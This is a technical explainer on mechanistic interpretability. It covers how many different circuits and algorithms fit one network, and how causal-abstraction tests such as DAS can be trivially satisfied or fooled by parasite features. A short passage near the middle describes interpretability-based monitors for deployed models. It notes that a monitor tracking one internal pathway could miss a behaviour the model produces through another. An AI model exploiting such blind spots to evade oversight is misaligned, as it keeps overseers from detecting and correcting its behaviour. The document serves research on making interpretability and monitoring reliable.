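In a second XOR network of the same size, one circuit has 24 readings. In both of the readings compared below, the first hidden layer computes NAND (the inputs are not both 1) and NOR (neither input is 1). In the next layer, neuron P computes "if NAND then NOR" and neuron Q computes "NAND or NOR". The two readings differ only in what the output neuron does.

| Inputs | NAND | NOR | P | Q | Reading 1: not P | Reading 2: Q and not P |
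|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first reading the output doesn't depend on Q, and in the second it does. The two readings predict different outputs only when P and Q are both 0, which no input produces. The interpretation step accepts both because it checks only whether a reading fits the activations on ordinary inputs.

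A researcher could create the missing combination by running the network on the inputs 0 and 1, where P is 0, and patching in Q's activation from the inputs 1 and 1, where Q is 0. The second reading would be wrong if the output stayed at 1, and the first would be wrong if it changed to 0.

Other readings of the same circuit differ in where they put a threshold. With a threshold of 0.777, neuron Q separates the case of two 1s from the rest, as in the table. With a threshold of 0.987, it separates the case of exactly one 1 from the rest. Q then holds the answer, so the output neuron only has to copy it and can ignore P.

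These totals overstate how much the explanations differ. For the second network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 XOR formulas they could build from AND, OR and NOT in up to three steps. Only four passed the activation-swapping test anywhere in the network, and two of those restate the other two with intermediate values negated. Of the two distinct formulas, one is "at least one input is 1, but not both", and the other adds a redundant second check that at least one input is 1. Much of the remaining choice was about where in the network the steps were computed, because two neurons in the first layer could each play the same part.

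#### Larger networks and more tasks

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from formulas. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of a formula, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. The true counts are higher because the search skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network.

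Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity for each gate. The decline stopped at about four gates. Language models perform far more tasks but are also far larger, so we can't tell from these experiments which difference would matter more. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the number of readings per circuit from about 2,300 to 16,400.

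Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. They could not list all of its circuits, so they examined only the last few layers and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. Each works when attached to the complete earlier part of the network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits. This extends the result about circuits to image data, but does not show how many algorithms would fit.

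### Many circuits in a language model

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for alternatives to one they already have. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for alternative circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They found one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for each connection the new circuit shared with the first. They set everything outside each circuit to zero, so each had to work on its own.

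The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both rank the correct name higher on every test prompt. They share 96 connections, which is 4.1% of the connections that appear in either circuit, the usual measure of overlap. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 connections, so the overlap is above chance but very small. On eight other benchmarks, pairs of circuits with accuracies above 91% overlapped by 5% to 11%.

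Chen and colleagues argue that one network can fit many explanations because its components add their outputs to the residual stream. The final answer depends on a sum, and different sets of numbers can have the same sum. If a circuit needs contributions that total 5, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 are available, then 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both work. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections, which allows an enormous number of combinations. A circuit also only has to score the right name above the wrong one. Chen and colleagues prove that several faithful circuits with little overlap must exist if the contributions add up roughly linearly and the model's answers have some margin.

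Their experiment shows that GPT-2 small contains several sets of connections that can do the task. They also argue that the model uses these alternatives in normal operation, unlike backup heads that become active only after damage. The evidence for this is weaker, because ablating nearly everything outside a circuit can change how its components behave.

The criterion for choosing circuits also affects how much they can differ. When Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning on IOI and rewarded only correct answers, the least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When they rewarded matching the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap rose to 34%. The stricter criterion reduced the number of very different circuits but allowed more than one circuit.

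The problem may also vary from prompt to prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a test of every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of pretrained models. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

Two circuits with few connections in common may carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou and colleagues examined this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and the first five words again. The model should then produce the target. The researchers used five conditions, drawing words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4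 billion parameters) and obtained 75 circuits.

Most of the apparent difference between the models' circuits for rare and common words came from the search and the sample of words, not from word frequency. In the largest model, circuits for different frequency bands overlapped by only 37% on average, but circuits from separate runs on the same band overlapped by only 39%.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the remaining differences mattered. They started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one. These additions improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. If connections found only with rare words did something special for rare words, they should have helped little with common ones. Swapping activations between prompts from different bands also changed the model's answer as reliably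 as swapping them within a band.

In every model except the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the connections common to all five and the full circuits. The connections shared by most conditions were therefore enough for the task in these models. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement also produced circuits that differed in structure but worked almost equally well on each other's inputs.

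One clear asymmetry appeared in the largest model, where circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on prompts with more common words, but accuracy in the other direction was only 71.7%. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the connections in the circuits for more common words.

#### A case where the mechanisms do differ

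Finding no functional difference means little if the tests could not have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore built a positive control, a case where they knew two mechanisms were present. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or give an answer from a memorised table.

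Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but preserved the memorised rule, and ablating the MLPs in those layers did the opposite. The two rules therefore relied on different components in these six models. Makou and colleagues established this before they searched for circuits.

They then applied the same procedure to these six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and worked almost perfectly on each other's data. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, and adding the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms when one depends on attention and the other on MLPs. It might still miss subtler differences, such as two algorithms using the same connections at different positions in the text, because these circuits do not record positions.

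Other researchers have found circuits that are not interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task. Each circuit remained faithful on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. A model may use different mechanisms for different versions of what a researcher calls one task, in which case both circuits could be correct but neither would explain the whole task. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also reports that circuits obtained through different but defensible analyses were not functionally interchangeable.

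Two circuits can therefore have low overlap whether the network uses one mechanism or several. Testing each circuit on the other's inputs can help distinguish these cases, as it did in the positive control.

### How the measurement changes the overlap

The amount of overlap between two circuits also depends on what the researcher extracts and compares. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step in simple logical proofs written in the language of the proof checker Lean. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. The circuits might really differ because the networks are different, but the measured overlap changed greatly even when the circuits stayed the same.

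Sheng and Fu counted how many of a circuit's routing connections involved each attention head and compared the ten highest-scoring heads in the two models. On problems that both models solved, the overlap was 0.666, the value for two lists of ten that share eight heads. However, many heads had tied scores, and the procedure broke ties by list order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties randomly, the overlap fell to 0.028, or less than one shared head on average.

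When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was 0.163, close to the 0.155 they got by drawing groups at random in proportion to their scores. A high overlap can be just as uninformative. They extracted a circuit twice from the same model and found an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report their threshold and scoring rule, how they broke ties, and what overlap to expect by chance. Readers could then check whether a claim that two models share a circuit depends on an arbitrary choice, though this wouldn't make an explanation unique.

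### Choosing the simplest explanation

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the explanation with the fewest parts still left more than one candidate in their experiments. They also question why one extra neuron should be a reason to reject an entirely different account. The ranking can also depend on which parts are counted, since a circuit with few attention heads may have many connections.

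The smallest circuit may also work differently from the network. Chen and colleagues looked for the connections that their IOI circuits had in common and reduced them to three. These run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. With everything else set to zero, these three connections choose the correct name 86.7% of the time.

Head 10.7, the copy suppression head, normally lowers the logit of "Mary" on IOI sentences. In the three-connection circuit, its queries and keys receive no information about the sentence, so it probably attends equally to every position. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would then suppress "John" more. If so, the circuit produces the right answer through an effect that the ablation created.

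None of the three connections is necessary on its own, since removing any one from the full model leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowers it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues searched again with all three banned, they found no accurate circuit for the whole task, but they found accurate circuits for each of the two possible orders of the names separately.

We can choose between explanations by simplicity, but this ignores part of the evidence about what the model does. Preferring the simplest explanation would be safe if training reliably produced the simplest algorithm for a task. The overlapping heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in models doing arithmetic, and the influence of the object word on IOI errors, suggest that it often doesn't.

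### Describing mechanisms more coarsely

If many circuits carry out one computation, researchers could describe the computation and leave out the individual connections. Sun and Toneva (2026) develop a version of this idea in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treating two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Researchers can then ask whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying it.

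Their test starts by making variants of each model. Sun and Toneva alter components outside the model's circuit, on the assumption that this leaves its algorithm unchanged. They then measure how accurately a linear transformation can convert the internal activations of one network into those of another. Finally, they check whether each model is closer to its own variant than to the other model. If p is the share of comparisons in which the variant is closer, the score is

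congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

Two models with the same algorithm should be about as similar to each other as to their own variants. In that case p, the probability that a model is closer to its own variant than to the other model, is near one half, and the score is near 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, p is 1 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on a task with known algorithms, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks that implemented each. Scores were high between networks with the same program. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The test therefore also reflected how similar the algorithms were.

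On the IOI task, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the families use different circuits. But two Pythia models had unexpectedly high scores with particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not say why.

The IOI result also depends on the circuits published in those earlier studies, because Sun and Toneva used them to decide which components they could safely alter. If a model has several valid circuits, a component outside one may belong to another. The test therefore still relies on a choice of circuit, even though it doesn't require choosing an interpretation.

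A coarser description also gives up information. At one extreme, an interpretation could include every detail of the circuit. It would be unambiguous, because only that exact circuit would implement it, but it would simplify nothing. At the other extreme, an interpretation could treat the whole model as a single step from input to output. Every network with the same behaviour would then implement it, including networks with completely different algorithms.

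Researchers have to choose a level between these extremes, and the right level may differ between tasks. Li and Subramani found whole heads and MLP layers too coarse and single neurons too fine. A coarse account may be correct but fail to identify which component must be changed to alter the behaviour.

### Asking only for prediction and control

Researchers can also ask which explanations are useful instead of which one is correct. Méloux and colleagues describe this pragmatic position, in which an explanation must predict what the network will do or help people change it, but need not be the only one that does. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system in different terms but predict the same motion.

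This position has already come up in a dispute about interventions. Critics of one method warned that it could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that the method's explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model.

Two major research groups have moved away from seeking a complete account of how networks work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes judging their work by measurable progress on problems that matter for safety. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*. Tools that translate internal activity into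 text have been easier to develop, and Anthropic uses them in monitors for its deployed models. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

People can test this approach without knowing the model's algorithm, for example by checking whether a monitor catches the cases it should. But the explanation may not describe the model's mechanism, so there is less reason to expect it to hold in untested conditions. If a model can produce the same behaviour through several pathways, a monitor that tracks one of them could work throughout testing and then miss the behaviour when the model uses another.

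The standard also depends on what people want to predict. Either reading in the table is enough to predict the XOR network's outputs, since both are right on all four inputs. But someone who wants to delete neuron Q has to know which reading is correct, because without Q the network would still compute XOR under the first reading and would always output 0 under the second.

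## When causal abstraction fits any algorithm to any network

Méloux and colleagues tested their formulas for XOR by swapping activations between inputs. This test comes from causal abstraction, the theory with the most exact definition available of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if changing a step of the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding part of the network. If researchers set no limits on what counts as the corresponding part, almost any algorithm fits almost any network, including untrained ones.

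### Swapping one step of an algorithm

The theory treats an algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. For example, psychologists test relational reasoning with a task in which a person sees two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm has two steps:

1. Compute L, whether the objects in the left pair are the same, and R, whether those in the right pair are the same.
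2. Answer yes if L and R have the same value.

An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one input, the base, but gives one variable the value it has on another input, the source. Suppose the base is circle, circle, star, moon. L is "same" and R is "different", so the answer is no. If the source is cup, key, hat, hat, then L is "different" on the source. Using this value in the base run makes L match R, so the answer changes to yes.

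If a network implements this algorithm, some part of it carries L, and patching that part from the source into the base should also change the network's answer to yes. This is a demanding prediction because the correct answers to the base and the source are both no, so the network can't produce a yes by copying the source's answer.

An alignment map specifies which part of the network carries each variable and how to translate activations into the variable's values. In the strictest version of the theory, each variable has its own set of neurons, and every swap must match. Real networks rarely achieve this, so researchers report the share of swaps that match:

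IIA = (swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts) / (all swaps tested)

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a tiny network to show that single neurons can be the wrong parts to swap. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and it should answer yes only if both are 1. It has two neurons:

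h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. The proposed algorithm stores x₁ and x₂ separately and then checks whether both are 1. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the base's first variable with the source's should produce a yes.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
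| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | no |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | yes |
| Base with h₁ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | no |
| Base with the first rotated coordinate from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | yes |

Swapping h₁ fails because each neuron mixes the two inputs. The weights rotate the pair (x₁, x₂) by 20 degrees, so rotating (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees separates the inputs again. If the experimenter swaps the first rotated coordinate and then undoes the rotation, the network gives the predicted answer for every base and source.

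Swapping h₁ fails for only this one of the 16 possible pairs of base and source, so its IIA is 94%. A network that always output no would score 75%. A map that assigns the variables to the wrong parts can therefore have a fairly high IIA.

### Learning the alignment map

Nobody knows in advance which rotation to use on a real network. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns one from examples:

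1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and a number of dimensions for each variable.
2. For many pairs of base and source inputs, the researcher computes the answer that the algorithm gives after the swap.
3. The network runs on both inputs. The current map rotates the two activation vectors, the chosen coordinates pass from source to base, and the reverse rotation restores the vector to its original form.
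4. The rest of the network runs on this vector. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the algorithm's answer more probable, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

The researcher then measures IIA on pairs held out from training. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. DAS is still in use. In 2026, Feucht and colleagues described a version that looks for a variable in a small number of dimensions.

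Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% for L and R in a small network trained on the task with two pairs. They also reached 100% in a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed in one word, and the proposed variable was whether the word in the first sentence implies the word in the second, as "dog" implies "mammal".

Further analysis showed that the two perfect scores had different explanations. The language model's supposed variable could be split into a representation of the first word and a representation of the second, so the model was storing both words at that point, not the relation between them. The representations of L and R, by contrast, could not be split into representations of the individual objects. IIA alone could not distinguish these cases because swapping both words together has the same effect on the answer as swapping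 the relation.

### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

A rotation is only one kind of alignment map. The general definition requires a map to be reversible, so that the experimenter can return from the new coordinates to the network's activations, but the map can otherwise be as complicated as anyone likes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the definition trivial. Their theorem has five premises:

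1. **Countable inputs.** The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. **Distinct hidden states.** Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. **Reachable answers.** At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that would make the rest of the network give it.
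4. **Enough room.** The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. **Correct answers.** The network solves the task.

If these hold, then for any algorithm that solves the task, whatever its intermediate steps, there is an alignment map under which every interchange intervention gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

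In the proof, the map does the computing. In the earlier example, the base is circle, circle, star, moon and the source is cup, key, hat, hat. Because different inputs have different hidden states, a map can turn each state into coordinates that each encode the entire input. The coordinate assigned to L then encodes all four objects, so anyone who can decode it can work out L.

After the swap, that coordinate encodes the source's objects while the other coordinates still encode the base's. No single input produces this combination, so the proof can define the reverse map to send it to a hidden state from which the network outputs yes. In effect, the reverse map computes L from the source and R from the base, compares them, and returns a hidden state that already contains the result. The later layers only have to convert that result into an output.

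Because the list of inputs is countable, there are always enough unused states to choose from. The premise that the network answers correctly is necessary because the map and its reverse cancel out when no swap is made, so the network's ordinary answers have to match the algorithm's without help from the map.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the premise of distinct hidden states holds with probability 1 for a randomly initialised transformer with unlimited numerical precision. In a small trained network, they compared the hidden states of 1.28 million inputs and found no two alike. The premise that every answer is reachable can fail for language models with very large vocabularies, although they cite evidence that such models can usually still produce every token.

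### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A map proven to exist might still be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues used DAS to train maps of increasing complexity. The simplest assigned variables to individual neurons, the next used linear transformations as expressive as rotations, and the most complex were non-linear, reversible neural networks.

On the task with two pairs, L and R seemed easy to find early in the network and hard to find in its third layer when the maps were linear. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to 100% in every layer. The most complex map also scored above 80% on networks with random weights.

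The IOI experiments used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm had one variable, the order of the names. If the person giving the object is named first, the algorithm outputs the second name; otherwise it outputs the first. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. They could also align the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task.

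These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They are possible because IIA counts only runs with a swap, and in those runs the map can supply the answer.

The 410-million-parameter model begins to do the task at around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers aligned it with the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only as training went on, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. The complexity of the map required is therefore informative about the model even when a perfect score isn't. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task as well.

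More powerful maps can also make two algorithms hard to tell apart. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", which is equivalent to "b and (a or c)". With linear maps, the second formula fitted the later layers better, and IIA for the first fell towards 50%. With non-linear maps, both formulas fitted almost perfectly, so the fits gave no evidence about which one the network follows.

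Failing to find a map is weak evidence against an algorithm. One proposed algorithm for the task with two pairs stored the first object and computed everything else in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map exists. A non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples with an accuracy above 99%, but not 1.28 million, so the map was probably too small. On the IOI task, Sutter and colleagues also failed to align the algorithm with one of five trained versions of the largest model, although that version had learned the task. They suspect that they had not trained the map well enough.

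### The same problem in philosophy

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that philosophers had raised a version of this problem decades earlier. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, on a simple view of what it means to run a program, nearly everything runs every program.

The simple view requires only a mapping from a system's physical states to a program's states that gets the sequence right. Suppose a program passes through states A, B, A, B, while a rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states. If we label the rock's first and third states A and its second and fourth B, the rock follows the program's sequence. This match comes entirely from our choice of labels, and we could label the rock's states to fit any other program of the same length. The argument requires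 the rock's states to be distinct, much as the theorem about networks requires distinct hidden states.

David Chalmers replied that a program's state normally has several parts, and that a system runs the program only if it has corresponding parts with the same causal relations between them. The system must also be such that it would have behaved correctly in situations that didn't arise, so matching one sequence of events isn't enough. The labelled rock fails this test because the labels imply nothing about what would have happened if one part of the state had been different.

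Causal abstraction assigns each variable to a separate part of the network and tests what happens when that part changes, which appears to meet Chalmers's demand. But if the alignment map can define the parts in any way, it also determines what counts as changing one of them. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore describe the result as an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones.

They illustrate the difficulty with two circuits for the task with two pairs. One computes L and R and compares them. The other computes L, then computes the answer directly from all four objects, with no component for R. We can still define R in the second circuit as "whether L agrees with the answer", which always gives the right value. Under this definition, the second circuit implements the first circuit's algorithm. But to change L without changing R, an experimenter would also have to rewrite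 how the circuit computes its answer.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that such a circuit implements the algorithm, because the definition allows someone to control the circuit in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that this makes the algorithm a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, and a contrived map is unlikely to help them predict this.

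Accepting this reply preserves the definition but loses most of what interpretability researchers wanted from it, because saying that a network implements an algorithm no longer distinguishes that algorithm from the alternatives. To make a useful claim, researchers have to show that the algorithm fits the network through a suitable kind of map, and they have to say which maps are suitable.

### Allowing only linear maps

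Researchers usually respond by allowing only rotations or other linear maps. A linear map can't assign an arbitrary output to every combination of inputs, so the proof no longer works. The restriction also partly reflects how networks operate, since each layer first applies linear operations to its input and can easily use information that is encoded linearly.

Not all networks store everything this way. Some small recurrent networks store a sequence of symbols using a vector's direction for the symbol and its length for the position, and a linear map cannot separate the positions. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, while Sutter and colleagues see growing evidence of non-linear representations, including a circle for the days of the week and a helix for numbers. A circle does lie in a plane, though, which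 a linear map can isolate as a whole.

#### Dormant pathways

Even rotations can produce misleading results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a single direction can change the output through a normally inactive pathway.

Suppose a layer's activation has two coordinates, d and s. Later layers ignore d and respond only to s. On prompt A the activation is (1, 0), and on prompt B it is (−1, 0). Patching d from A into B has no effect because nothing uses it. Patching s has no effect because it is 0 on both prompts. But DAS can choose the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. Patching along v changes B's activation to

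(−1, 0) + √2 · v = (0, 1)

Now s is 1, a value it has on neither prompt, and the output changes. The difference between the prompts came from d and the effect on the output came from s, although the network never connects d and s.

MLP layers offer many opportunities for this. In GPT-2 small, each one compresses 3,072 neurons into a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in one such layer that seemed to encode the position of a name in IOI sentences, even though Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributes very little to the task. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further experiments confirmed that the model uses it. They consider patches in the residual stream less prone to the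 illusion.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that a genuine representation can also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, according to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). For example, a network might store a variable by moving d and s together, from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), even though later layers read only s. The diagonal is then the right direction to patch, and it isn't an illusion just because its d component has no effect.

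This is a good objection to treating ignored directions as proof of an illusion, but it doesn't make the two examples equivalent. Patching s alone changes the output in Wu's case, because s differs between the prompts, but does nothing in the case of the dormant pathway. An experimenter who knows which directions later layers ignore can therefore separate the two parts and patch each one.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the dormant pathway might be real. The layer could contain two representations of the variable whose effects normally cancel out, and patching along the diagonal would disturb only one of them. They think this is unlikely because it would have to happen in every MLP layer between two components that communicate the variable.

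#### Parasite features

*Parasite Features*, which shares several authors with the paper on the triviality theorem, describes a more general problem. It assumes that one direction separates two groups of inputs and another steers the output. If the groups are distinct and compact enough, some reversible linear map will connect the two directions and pass every swap test, even if the model does not connect them. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

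The test case was a rule that English doesn't have, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. Under this rule, "The woman next to the counter" should continue with "are". A competent model encodes the subject's gender and can produce either verb, but there is no reason for it to choose the verb by gender.

An example with two coordinates, g for gender and n for number, shows what a general linear map can do that a rotation can't. Suppose g is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", n is −1 for both because both are singular, and the model produces a plural verb when n is above 0. If an experimenter swaps one rotated coordinate from the "woman" prompt into the "man" prompt, n can rise by at most 1, to 0, so the verb stays singular. A linear map that also stretches the space can turn the same difference in gender into a rise in n of 2 or more, which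 makes the verb plural.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained maps that rotate the whole activation and then apply a general linear transformation to only two dimensions. In Pythia-1B, these maps strongly controlled the verb through the subject's gender. Ordinary rotations had some effect but were much less consistent.

They then turned to a variable that researchers might actually propose, the carry variable for two-digit addition in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so swapping the carry from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searching with rotations did not find such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but searching with slightly more flexible maps did. Someone who looked only at the swaps would have concluded that the model uses column addition.

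Two checks suggest that the model doesn't use this variable. Removing the two dimensions from its activations only lowered its accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. Other components might have compensated for the loss, so this is strong evidence but not proof.

The other check was to move activations to many points in the two dimensions and record the model's answers. For subject–verb agreement, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the supposed carry, both groups of prompts lay in a region where the answer stayed the same, and the answer changed only when the experimenter pushed the activation out of that region in an unrelated direction. The same difference between carry and non-carry problems could also change the sum by amounts other than 10, which carrying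 would not explain.

### Penalising complicated maps

Researchers could penalise non-linear maps for complexity instead of banning them. This would favour the trained IOI model over the untrained one, since the trained model needs a simpler map.

Researchers had earlier faced the same problem with probes. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn the property on its own, so its success may reveal little about the network. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or counting the information needed to describe it, but they never agreed on one solution.

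Sutter, Minder and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If a complicated map scores 98% and a simple one scores 85%, nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity the extra 13 points justify. A heavy penalty on complexity could reject the correct algorithm because the network stores a variable in a complicated form, and a light one could accept an algorithm that the map carries out by itself.

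A penalty also wouldn't remove parasite features, because the maps that find them are barely more complex than rotations. Limiting how far a map can stretch the activations would address part of the problem. Sun and Toneva impose such a limit on the linear maps in their definition of a representation, though for a different purpose.

### Testing the map on new inputs

The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting. Constructing it requires every hidden state in advance, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that anyone could learn it from a sample and apply it to other inputs. Testing on new inputs should therefore expose maps that do the computing themselves.

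The result depends on how different the new inputs are. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues measured the perfect scores on untrained models, the test sentences were new, but the names in them had appeared in the maps' training data. When they tested with entirely new names, the non-linear map no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it still scored 100%, and a linear map scored reasonably high. The maps for the untrained model had apparently learned facts about particular names, while those for the trained model had learned something that applies to names in general.

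Of the remedies, this one works best on the original problem, and it lets researchers keep non-linear maps. It works less well against parasite features. A direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects will usually do so in new sentences too, and a direction that changes the verb will still change it. The maps in *Parasite Features* worked on prompts held out from training, so a map can generalise even if the model doesn't use the variable.

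A stronger test is to use the variable to predict what the model will do when nobody intervenes. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite experiments in which researchers used linear maps to locate a variable, then presented the task in an unfamiliar form. One such question asked whether a price in Turkish lira lay between two others. The variable helped predict which of the new questions the model would answer correctly. The map could not have supplied these answers, because the model gave them in runs where no one changed its activations.

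## Test networks with a known algorithm

When nobody knows a network's algorithm, it is hard to tell whether a check has given the wrong result. Some researchers therefore build networks that carry out a chosen algorithm and test whether an interpretability method can find it.

### From a program to weights

In 2021, Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Some operations act on each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Others choose a set of positions and average a value over them, as an attention head does. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights without training.

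Their main example outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Miller and colleagues used the same program to show that the correct circuit depends on the ablation. It has three lines:

1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` gives a position the value 1 if its token is "x" and 0 otherwise.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and every earlier one.
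3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the first variable over the selected positions.

Tracr represents the program as a graph, works out which values each variable can take, and translates each step into an MLP or attention block. It then assigns the blocks to layers, reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, and fills in the weights. This program needs 14 dimensions: twelve for the input and one each for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

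The first line becomes an MLP layer that writes a 1 into the `is_x` dimension wherever the token is "x". The other two lines become one attention head. Its query and key weights compare position numbers, giving a score of 100 to each selected position and 0 to the rest. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so the selected positions share the attention equally and the others get practically none. A marker at the start of the text scores 50, which means it gets attention only if the program selects nothing else. The head's remaining weights read `is_x` and write its average into `frac_prevs`. For the input "xacx", the calculation is:

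| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x`, from the MLP layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention to each position so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| `frac_prevs`, from the head | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

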